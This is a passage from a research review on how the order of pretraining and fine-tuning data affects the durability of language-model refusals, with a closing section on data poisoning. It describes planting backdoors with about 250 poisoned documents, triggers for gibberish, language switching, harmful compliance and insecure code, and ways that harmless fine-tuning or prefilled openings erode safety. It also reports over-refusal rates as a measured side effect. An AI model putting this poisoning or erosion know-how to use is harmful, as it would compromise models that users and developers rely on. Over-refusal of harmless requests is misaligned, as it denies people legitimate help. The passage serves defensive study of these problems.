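The result for synthetic educational text is harder to explain. After DPO, the model trained on it had an overall refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety model's, although it was much less protected on AdvBench. Lu and colleagues call the effect partial and the protection selective. But textbook-style writing did nearly as well on average, so safety content may not be the only thing that matters. The researchers suspect that refusals are harder to erode when a model has also seen reasoning about why a request is harmful.

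Averaged over the three tests, a single pass through the safety text gave about nine-tenths as much protection as the usual 2.3 passes, with less than half the tokens.

The result also held in a second family of models. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points when the model had last read web text and by 10.5 points when it had last read safety text. This comparison is less clean because the safety model started almost 5 points lower, at 79.6%, though it still finished about 10 points higher.

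### The same text in opposite orders

To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two copies of the checkpoint on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many points of refusal each copy then lost during DPO.

| Harmful requests | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
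| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 |

This is the strongest result in the study because content and quantity are the same in both columns. The average difference is 15 points, nearly twice the difference between safety text and web text in the main experiment. The model given safety text first lost slightly more than the model given only web text, so 500 million tokens of other text were enough to cancel the benefit.

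However, even the "first" position falls within the last 2% of pretraining, and the test did not include safety text placed in the first half of the run or spread throughout it. Learning-rate decay can also weaken the effect of the last text in a run, so a different schedule might give a different result.

*Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026), a study of general text quality, similarly reports that pretraining worked better when it ended with the highest-scoring data. Starting with that data alone made almost no difference, likely in part because using the best data first leaves only worse data for the end.

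### How large the window has to be

A window of 500 million tokens is about 1% of the 49 billion that came before it. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison from later checkpoints of the same model, where the same window is a much smaller share of the preceding tokens. The last column shows how much more refusal the web model lost than the safety model. The first figure is slightly higher than in the main experiment because these results include the overlapping prompts.

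| Tokens before the window | Window as a share of earlier training | Reduction in erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across the three seeds, so the true effect could easily be zero. At 4 trillion tokens, the safety window had no visible benefit, and the safety model scored 4 points lower than the web model on XSTest.

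The researchers attribute the decline to the shrinking share. But more pretraining also seems to make refusals more durable, whatever the window contains. After DPO, the models from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint still refused about 85% of harmful requests, so safety text had less erosion to prevent. A second series of runs avoids this problem by keeping the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shortening the window. A 50-million-token window still gave clear protection, but a 5-million-token window gave almost none.

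If safety text must make up about 1% of all pretraining tokens, a large run would need a great deal of it. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, so its final window would need about 59 billion tokens of safety text, roughly 270 times as much unique text as Lu and colleagues had.

### Keeping the unwanted refusals too

The safety window also preserved refusals that a developer would want to remove. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless or borderline requests that look harmful, DPO removed 13.5 points more of the web model's refusals than of the safety model's. This difference is about as large as the biggest one on harmful requests, so the safety window seems to have preserved refusals in general. In the Pythia models, however, both windows led to the same over-refusal rate, about 38%, so this side effect may be avoidable.

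The safety model also scored slightly lower on general ability, averaging 40.2% on four benchmarks compared with 41.1% for the web model. The difference was already there before DPO.

A more troubling result is that a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' replies were. If the web model refused less but its replies were hardly more harmful, many of them probably gave an attacker little real help, which would not be surprising from a model with 1 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence about how long refusals last, but much weaker evidence that the safety window would prevent harm.

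### Finding the difference in advance

Before running the next stage of training, a developer would like to know which of two similar models will hold up better. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, studied this problem for mathematical reasoning, using hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one series based on Llama 3, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. In one case, eight epochs of SFT gave a better score than two epochs on the same examples, but a worse score after RL.

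Two other measurements predicted the outcome of RL better. One was the loss on worked solutions that the model had not seen, which rose when SFT went on too long. The other was the fraction of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts. RL can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one, so a model that always fails in the same way gains little from RL.

The first measurement is relevant to the earlier finding by Kopiczko and colleagues that many epochs of SFT improved reasoning even while loss on unseen examples rose. Their models did not go through RL afterward, and the results from Kang and colleagues suggest that some of those gains might not have lasted if they had. Nobody has shown that either measurement predicts whether refusals will erode.

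*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* trained tiny models on invented profiles meant to follow rules, such as that anyone named Bob is a builder. For one group of models, 40% of the profiles broke a rule throughout pretraining. For the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%, with the same overall amount of rule-breaking. After fine-tuning on correct profiles alone, the groups differed only when a prompt named Bob and asked directly for his job. The models trained with the rising share were less likely to get it wrong.

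The second group did better even though its pretraining ended with the worst data. In these small models, clean data mattered more at the start of pretraining than at the end, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found for refusals. The same researchers also taught models two copying tasks and then trained them to refuse one. Models that had mostly learned one task before the other rarely refused the wrong task. Models that had practiced both equally from the start often refused the wrong one early in the refusal training, apparently because they used the same internal pathway for both. But only 22 of the 100 models with equal practice learned both tasks well, so the comparison includes only a selected group of them.

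### Late safety training in larger models

Zhao and colleagues added safety text after pretraining, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave the base model prompts, a quarter of them unsafe. For each prompt, the model wrote a short document covering the goal, the relevant facts and the likely consequences, and then reasoned to an answer. A larger model filtered out the poor results. Midtraining on about 200 million tokens of the remaining text lowered the average attack success rate of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 34.1% to 6.6%.

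Most of this improvement remained after later training without safety data. After SFT on general examples alone, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time against the model with safety midtraining and 13.6% of the time against the model without it. Leaving safety prompts and rewards out of RL lowered safety by 1.4 points for the first model and 13.2 points for the second.

The Qwen3 models had trained on trillions of tokens, so 200 million was a far smaller share of their training than the share at which Lu and colleagues saw the effect disappear. The content of the safety data probably explains why the results differed. The Qwen3 models trained on complete refusals in chat format, and they became safer immediately. The safety window in Lu and colleagues' study did not raise refusal rates after SFT and only slowed their later decline.

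When Zhao and colleagues used the reasoning examples as SFT data, attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.5% when they used the same examples for midtraining. They did not test the examples earlier in pretraining. The balance of prompts also mattered, because midtraining on unsafe prompts alone brought the attack success rate to zero but sharply increased over-refusal.

The effect of late safety text doesn't always last. For comparison, the researchers gave other copies of the model 2.7 billion tokens of data from *Safety Pretraining* or 1.3 billion tokens of the documents about AI from Tice and colleagues. After SFT on general examples, attacks on the 4-billion-parameter versions succeeded 17.3% and 14.5% of the time, respectively, no less often than without a safety stage. The comparison is imperfect because the SFT examples came from different models.

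### Mixing the data in earlier

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, by Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, also studied differences that appear only after more training, but its results favor earlier exposure. The team trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages. Pretraining used 10 or 20 billion tokens of mostly web text. The second stage taught the model a target subject, such as music, until loss on unseen text about that subject stopped falling. The third stage trained it on 200 million tokens of something else, such as chemistry.

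In the first series, the researchers added the music text to pretraining, for at most one full pass. The benefit appeared only after the chemistry training, but the models that saw more music text early also saw more of it in total.

A second series of experiments removed that advantage. Every model made exactly one pass over the music text, and the researchers varied how much of that pass happened during pretraining. Models that saw more of the text in pretraining were worse at music after the second stage but better at it after the chemistry training. A developer who cares about both results would therefore divide the data between the two stages. Feng and colleagues say the best split lies between the extremes, though they also report that retention improved consistently as the share in pretraining rose.

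They explain the benefit with a simplified network in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, a and b. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can change. Suppose some features are useful only for music. If pretraining contains no music, these features stay at zero, and the second stage has to adjust features that other text also uses. The chemistry training then changes those features again, and the model forgets what it learned about music. If music makes up a fraction α of pretraining, a music feature of strength β has an effective strength of αβ. Once that passes a threshold, the model learns the feature, and chemistry training doesn't change it because chemistry text doesn't use it.

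When β is large, even a small share of early data can be enough. The argument depends on the later data not using the music features at all, and it is about a much simpler network than a language model.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. At 1 billion parameters, early exposure improved retention of music and of Tulu 3, a modern instruction collection that includes safety examples, but made no noticeable difference for FLAN, an older instruction collection. A finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model forgot some of its earlier SFT examples when it was fine-tuned on chemistry. It forgot examples that had been familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones, even when it had predicted both equally well before the chemistry training. That fits the theory, but the experiment did not control what this model saw in pretraining.

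### When a small collection does better late

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* makes a stronger case for an early start, advising developers to add specialized data "as early in training as possible." It mainly compares models that had such data mixed into pretraining with models that received it only in fine-tuning. Both kinds were then fine-tuned on the data for as many passes as helped. Early exposure lowered the final loss of 1-billion-parameter models by 0.8% on chemistry, 1.5% on mathematical proofs and 2.0% on music notation.

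On music notation, the model with early exposure matched the other model's best result with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. On proofs, it even beat a model with 3 billion parameters that had no early exposure. Early exposure also reduced the loss of general knowledge during fine-tuning. Replaying general text during fine-tuning helped the models without early exposure, but they still didn't catch up.

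The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the models with early exposure trained on the specialized data many more times. It also ends after fine-tuning on that data, so it doesn't show whether the specialized skill would survive further training.

With a smaller collection, adding the data late worked better. The researchers took a model trained on 180 billion tokens of general text and mixed in a 30-million-token music collection at a 1% share for the last 20 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, it did better than models that had trained on the same collection from the beginning. The researchers attribute this to overfitting from too much repetition in the models that started early. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the late model and the early model with the smallest share tried, 0.1% of 200 billion tokens, both saw 200 million tokens of music, or about seven passes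 through the collection. Those two models differed in the timing and concentration of the music data.

With a 300-million-token music collection, starting at the beginning of training worked well. The safety collection that Lu and colleagues used has 219 million unique tokens, which is between the 30 million and 300 million tokens of the two music collections, so the music results don't establish when to use it. Many developers have far less refusal data, and the 30-million-token result may be a better guide for them.

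### Whether "last" and "early" conflict

The experiments differ in what they compare and in what happens afterward.

| Study | Comparison | Later training | Same total exposure? | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, order test | Safety text in the last 500 million tokens or the 500 million before | SFT, then DPO | Yes | 1 billion |
| Feng and colleagues | Target data partly in pretraining or only after it | Fine-tuning on another subject | In one series | 1 billion |
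| *The Finetuner's Fallacy* | Specialized data throughout pretraining, near its end or not at all | Fine-tuning on the same data | Mostly not | 3 billion |
| Zhao and colleagues | Safety text in midtraining or not at all | SFT or RL | No | 8 billion |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "early." In the two studies that favor early exposure, the safety data ran through the final steps of pretraining, so the models had both early and recent exposure. The start-time experiments by Sam and colleagues have the same limitation. None of these studies tests whether safety text seen only in the first half of pretraining still helps.

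The findings also agree more than they seem to. The models in the final-window experiment learned to refuse during SFT, so the safety text just before SFT was a kind of early exposure. Feng and colleagues' theory predicts that related text before SFT should make refusals last longer, and it did. The theory explains the order test less well, since the same safety text lost its benefit there after only 500 million tokens of web text. Perhaps the web text used some of the same features, or the safety window was too short for separate features to form.

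Refusals may depend more on recent training text, while values may depend more on long exposure. When Minder and colleagues moved the same reflections from pretraining to midtraining, the models' values got worse, but their resistance to harmful requests did not. Lu and colleagues found that placing safety text late affected refusals but had no consistent effect on stated values or sycophancy. Two experiments on small models are weak evidence for this difference, particularly since one had a single training run per condition.

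A direct test would train three otherwise identical models on the same safety text, one in the first half of pretraining, one in the final window and one throughout, and then apply the same SFT and DPO to all three. Nobody has done this at any size, and nobody has published a test of either early or late refusal text at frontier scale. The closest is OpenAI's experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, but it used stories about AI instead of refusals.

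## How the order of fine-tuning tasks changes which refusals survive

After a model has learned to refuse harmful requests, its developer or a customer often fine-tunes it for particular tasks, such as writing code or summarizing the news. Fine-tuning on each task can weaken refusals even if the data contains nothing harmful, and how much they weaken depends partly on the order of the tasks.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

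*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early demonstration, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers trained each model for one epoch on Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent it 330 harmful requests and counted the replies that GPT-4 rated most harmful on a five-point scale. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of these replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama 2, it rose from under 1% to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally raised the share more.

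Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on grade-school math substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the damage to the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize." The base version of the model had no safety training, but starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening words of its replies.

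The chat model seems to have learned little more than how to begin a refusal. Its next-token probabilities on harmful answers differed from the base model's mostly in the first few tokens. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful text 42% of the time. Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more. People write sample refusals that refuse from the start, so the model sees no examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

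Qi and colleagues tested whether the opening tokens explain the loss of refusals by changing the fine-tuning objective to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate on a Llama model from 1.5% to 23.4%. The constrained version raised it only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. This is good evidence for the explanation in one model. But a Gemma model hardly lost any refusals when trained on the same data, and math training raised the Llama model's rate only to 3.3% even without the constraint.

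*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations can reveal that its response is harmful, even far into the response. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model that continues a harmful response may therefore still have the information it needs to stop, but not use it.

The depth of refusal training also depends on the order of the data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training on preference pairs in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of a response 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations for the damage from harmless data, including shallow refusals, the elasticity that Ji and colleagues described, and the similarity between the new data and the safety data.

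### Safety training before or after another task

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on one safety task and one general task, in both orders, with about 2,200 examples of each. The general tasks were three sets of science and common-sense questions. The safety tasks were labeling statements as toxic or not, answering questions that invite social stereotypes, and responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark.

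The model lost an average of 17.9 points of accuracy on the safety task when it trained on that task first and the general task second, but only 3.8 points on the general task when the order was reversed. These averages cover nine pairs of tasks, and a few large losses account for most of the difference. Accuracy on the stereotype questions fell by more than 40 points after training on either of two sets of lettered multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the toxicity labels fell by 38 points after training on yes-or-no questions, but by 7 points or less after training on the lettered questions.

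Each of these large losses occurred when the later task used the same answer format as the safety task. The new training may have overwritten the link between a kind of question and its answer, more than any general tendency to behave safely. The task of responding to criticism, which is closest to ordinary conversation, never lost more than 4.4 points. None of the tasks measured refusals. Ung and colleagues avoided using a chat model because refusals would have complicated the comparison.

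Their own explanation concerns the shape of the loss. After training on a task, the parameters sit near a minimum of that task's loss. If later training moves them by Δθ, the loss on the original task rises by approximately:

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ ‖Δθ‖²

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue, ρ, measures how sharply the loss curves in its steepest direction. The same movement does more damage at a sharp minimum than at a wide one. Two of the three safety tasks ended at much sharper minima than the general tasks. Sharpness explained 85% of the variation in forgetting, but with only six tasks, this is suggestive at best.

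A developer who can't put safety training last may be able to repair the damage with a small amount of safety data. In a third stage of training, 5% of the original safety examples, or roughly 110, nearly restored the lost accuracy.

### Three tasks in all six orders

Real models often go through more than two rounds of fine-tuning, and the losses in safety can accumulate. *SafeAnchor* (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on three domains in succession, and the model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6.

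In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested whether the order of fine-tuning tasks matters. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples per task, in all six possible orders. The table shows how often the models then complied with 240 harmful requests.

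| Order of tasks | Mistral: attack success rate | Llama: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code, summaries, questions | 76.2% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, questions, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Questions, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, questions, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Questions, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |

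Every order left both models less safe than they started, but the best and worst orders were 18 points apart for Mistral and 32 for Llama. Both models ended up least safe when science question answering came last. For Llama, this task raised the attack success rate to only 10.4% when it came first, compared with an average final rate of 47.7% when it came last.

That comparison overstates the effect of position, because a model that trains on the science questions last has already lost refusals from training on two other tasks. For Llama, the science questions alone added 4.6 points when they came first and 12.9 or 21.7 points when they came last. For Mistral, they added 13.3 points when they came first and only 3.7 or 8.4 when they came last. The harm from science questions therefore depends on both their position and the model.

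Coding raised Llama's attack success rate by 24.6 points when it was the first task, but lowered the rate in both models, by between 2.5 and 15 points, when it was the last. A model just trained on code might write worse answers to harmful requests, which would lower the rate even if the model had not started refusing again, because the judge counted only harmful answers.

The differences between orders are too large to be random noise from training. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama. The models' different starting points are a bigger complication. Mistral already complied with half of the harmful requests, while Llama refused most of them, so its refusal rate could fall further. A third model, Gemma 2 9B, started at 2.1% compliance and ended between 5.8% and 15.4%, so the order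 mattered less for Gemma in absolute terms.

The researchers also trained only small adapters, using LoRA, which freezes the model's own parameters and trains small matrices that are added to them. Updating all the parameters might produce different losses or a different ranking of the orders.

### Replaying 500 safety examples

The same study tested replay, which Minder and colleagues had used to protect refusals during chemistry training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into each 5,000-example task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a suspicious-looking but harmless request with a helpful answer. The dose curve for refusals levels off at about 500 examples, but the models trained on the same 500 for three epochs in each of three tasks, or nine times in total.

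A model can learn from these examples in two ways, which the loss function combines:

L = CE(task answers) + β × CE(safety answers) + α × MSE(current scores, original scores)

CE is the cross-entropy loss. With β = 1 and α = 0, the model learns the supplied refusals and helpful answers again, as in ordinary fine-tuning. MSE is the mean squared difference between the raw token scores of the model in training and those the original model computed for the same text before any of the three tasks. With α = 1 and β = 0, the model learns to match the original model's outputs, a method called distillation.

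The two terms push toward different targets. Suppose the original model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 60%. The cross-entropy term keeps pushing this probability toward 100%. The matching term pushes it back toward 60%, whether training on science questions has lowered it to 30% or the cross-entropy term has raised it to 90%.

The table averages the results over three of the six orders. The over-refusal rates come from OR-Bench-Hard.

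| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Learning the safety answers again | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Relearning the refusals cut Mistral's attack success rate to 51.1 points below the original model's but raised its over-refusal rate by 53.4 points. Matching the original outputs lowered attack success by only 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Matching also preserves the original model's faults, so Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused about three-quarters of the harmless ones. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed under any of these methods,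 so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the differences in refusal behavior.

With both terms, the order of the tasks made little difference to the final attack success rate, which ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% for Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% for Llama over all six orders. How much over-refusal increases depends partly on which examples the developer replays. In two orders on Mistral, replaying equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points. The study did not vary the number of examples or test optimized attack strings.

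Matching works much better when the original model is already safe. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on a single task. Without replay, attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time after math, 46.4% after code and 6.2% after classifying film reviews. Matching the outputs on 250 or 500 stored safety examples kept all three rates below 1%. Even 50 stored examples held the rate to 3.5% when a tenth of the math data was harmful.

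The 66.0% after math is far above the 3.3% that Qi and colleagues measured after training Meta's chat version of the same model on the same kind of problems. The training settings and tests differ, but Meta's more extensive safety training may also have made refusals harder to remove.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction in the activations most closely associated with refusal and found it a poor guide to whether a model would still refuse harmful requests. In Mistral, this direction had turned about equally far from its original position in the model without replay, which complied with about 70% of harmful requests, and in the model that had learned the refusals again, which complied with 1%.

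### Two kinds of refusal in opposite orders

A model may also decline to answer because it doesn't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught three models to say "I don't know" and to refuse harmful requests, in both orders. They updated all the parameters instead of training small adapters.

| Model | Taught first | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Math problems solved | Trivia questions answered correctly |
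|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" | 69% | 15% | 67% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | Safety refusals | 95% | 75% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "I don't know" | 64% | 18% | 70% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety refusals | 95% | 66% | 60% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | "I don't know" | 73% | 32% | 52% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Safety refusals | 92% | 84% | 45% | 44% |

Models taught safety first refused far too much and lost general ability. They kept their refusals, though the experiments on other tasks might suggest they would forget them. Teaching safety last still produced more useful models, but here the benefit was fewer needless refusals.

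The content of the final stage explains much of this. The safety data also taught the models to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training on it alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests from 26% to 12%, while training on the "I don't know" data alone raised it to 60%. When Llama trained on both, its refusal rate ended up closer to the rate for whichever dataset came last. Qwen followed the same pattern, but Gemma didn't. Gemma refused 80% of harmless requests after safety training alone, but only 32% when the safety training followed "I don't know" training.

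Safety refusals and "I don't know" refusals also overlap inside the models, which may be why the second round of training could strengthen refusals from the first. A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals from a model's activations also recognized "I don't know" refusals with 80–86% accuracy. One trained on "I don't know" refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model less willing to answer in general, before it can learn to be selective about what it doesn't know.

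Training on the two datasets mixed together avoided most of the extra refusals, but all three models solved fewer math problems than when they learned to say "I don't know" first. Llama solved 52% instead of 67%.

The refusal rates for harmful requests are more useful for comparing the two orders than as absolute levels. Son and colleagues report that the original Llama model refused only 21% of harmful requests from AdvBench, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the same model gave harmful answers to only 1.2% of AdvBench requests. Son and colleagues also report only one trained model for each order, although the large increase in needless refusals appeared in all three model families.

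## How many poisoned documents plant a behavior

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful examples into a model's training data. Researchers study it mainly as a security threat, but their experiments also give the cleanest measurements of how much text it takes to change a model's behavior.

### A behavior with a known dose

Experiments on safety text rarely include a model that has seen none, because web pages already contain refusals, warnings and a lot of discussion of AI. Backdoor experiments avoid this problem. Researchers choose a trigger that is absent from the clean data and pair it with an unusual response in a fixed number of documents, so they know exactly how many examples of the pairing the model has seen. They can also use the same model as the control, because it should behave normally when the trigger is missing.

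### From 100 documents to 250

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted the behavior of producing gibberish after a trigger, which they could measure during pretraining without fine-tuning.

The researchers trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight setups in total. For each setup, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every run with three random seeds.

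With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The 420,000 poisoned tokens made up 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's 12 billion. The attack worked about equally well on both models, although the share differed by a factor of about 22.

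Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. If the attack's success depends on the number of documents rather than the percentage, an attacker needs about 600 times fewer.

The experiment locates the threshold only roughly because it tested no amounts between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. A small model might need 110 documents and a large one 240, and the final results would look the same. The training curves give some finer evidence, since models of different sizes began producing gibberish after similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

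### Count against share

Souly and colleagues tested more directly whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training data. They used a second behavior, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched languages about equally often, even though those trained with a lower share had also seen much more clean text.

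Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. A formula fitted to these runs gives the attack success rate for β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

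For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same range of data, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow.

Backdoors depend more on the number of examples than on their share of the fine-tuning data, but there is good reason to expect refusals to differ. Clean text doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on it should do little to change the model's response to that trigger. Refusals depend on words and requests that appear throughout ordinary data, so training on that data can change how the model responds to them. Lu and colleagues found that a fixed amount of safety text protected models less when they had already trained on more data.

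Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies of a planted text produced weaker memorization in a larger training set. Word-for-word recall may be easier to disrupt than a tendency to produce gibberish, which doesn't require the model to remember exact wording.

### Separate gradient steps

In the Pythia experiments, planting the behavior took more poisoned samples in total when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. The researchers tested shares of 10%, 25% and 50%, and inserted a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. How often they inserted one made little difference to the number of samples needed.

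Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on a behavior to learn it. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so 1,000 poisoned samples are spread over about two steps when they make up 50% of each batch and about ten when they make up 10%. The optimizer averages the gradients in a batch and rescales the result, so five times as many poisoned samples in one batch don't move the parameters five times as far. More steps also give the model more chances to correct what it still gets wrong. If so, a small set of safety examples would work better spread over many batches, though nobody has tested this with refusals.

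The number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant in much longer runs, because a fixed number would be spread farther apart and a model might forget each one before reaching the next. In the largest pretraining run, the 250 documents were about 1 billion tokens apart on average, at the lower end of the 1 to 5 billion tokens over which Zuo and colleagues' very small model forgot a passage. In a run as long as Olmo 3's, with 5.93 trillion tokens, the gap would be about 24 billion tokens. The published runs are too short to show whether the number needed would change.

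### Poison placed first, last or throughout

When poisoning began during pretraining made little difference to how quickly the model learned the planted behavior. Souly and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through pretraining, and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same low learning rate. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches.

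Every way the researchers mixed in the poison first reached nearly 100% success. Further training on clean text then slowly weakened the behavior, at a rate that depended on the mixture. One model lost the behavior faster than another at first but retained more of it after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three mixtures, so they draw no rule from these differences.

In fine-tuning, they tried three positions for the poisoned examples:

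- **Shuffled throughout:** This worked best, and the rule that count matters more than share comes from these runs.
- **All at the end:** With a constant learning rate, this worked about as well as shuffling if there were at least 100 poisoned examples. When the rate fell steadily, it mostly failed, because the last steps changed the model too little.
- **All at the start:** This mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed wore the behavior down. After 100,000 of them, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

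The failure at the end under a falling rate matches what Bergsma and colleagues and Luo and colleagues found for ordinary text.

With very few poisoned examples, the pattern reversed, and twenty examples worked at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Clean fine-tuning seems to have made the model harder to poison, since poisoning it at the end took fewer examples when less clean data came first. The researchers have no good explanation for this. Clean data therefore matters a great deal when it all comes before or after the poisoned examples, even if it hardly matters when the two are mixed.

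The learning rate also affected how many poisoned examples were needed. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The number of poisoned documents needed could stay constant across model sizes because two effects offset each other. Larger models usually train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they may also learn more from each example. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported early evidence of the second effect. After fine-tuning with 100 poisoned samples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts as a 770-million-parameter one.

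Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested data poisoning on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One set taught the models to answer harmful requests, another taught political bias, and a third taught them to write insecure code only in a certain year.

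After five epochs, larger models had learned significantly more of the harmful compliance and the bias. The result for insecure code, the only one of the three behaviors with a trigger, pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable. Because every dataset was the same size, the study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. Its lowest share was also about 3,000 times the share that worked in the largest pretraining run.

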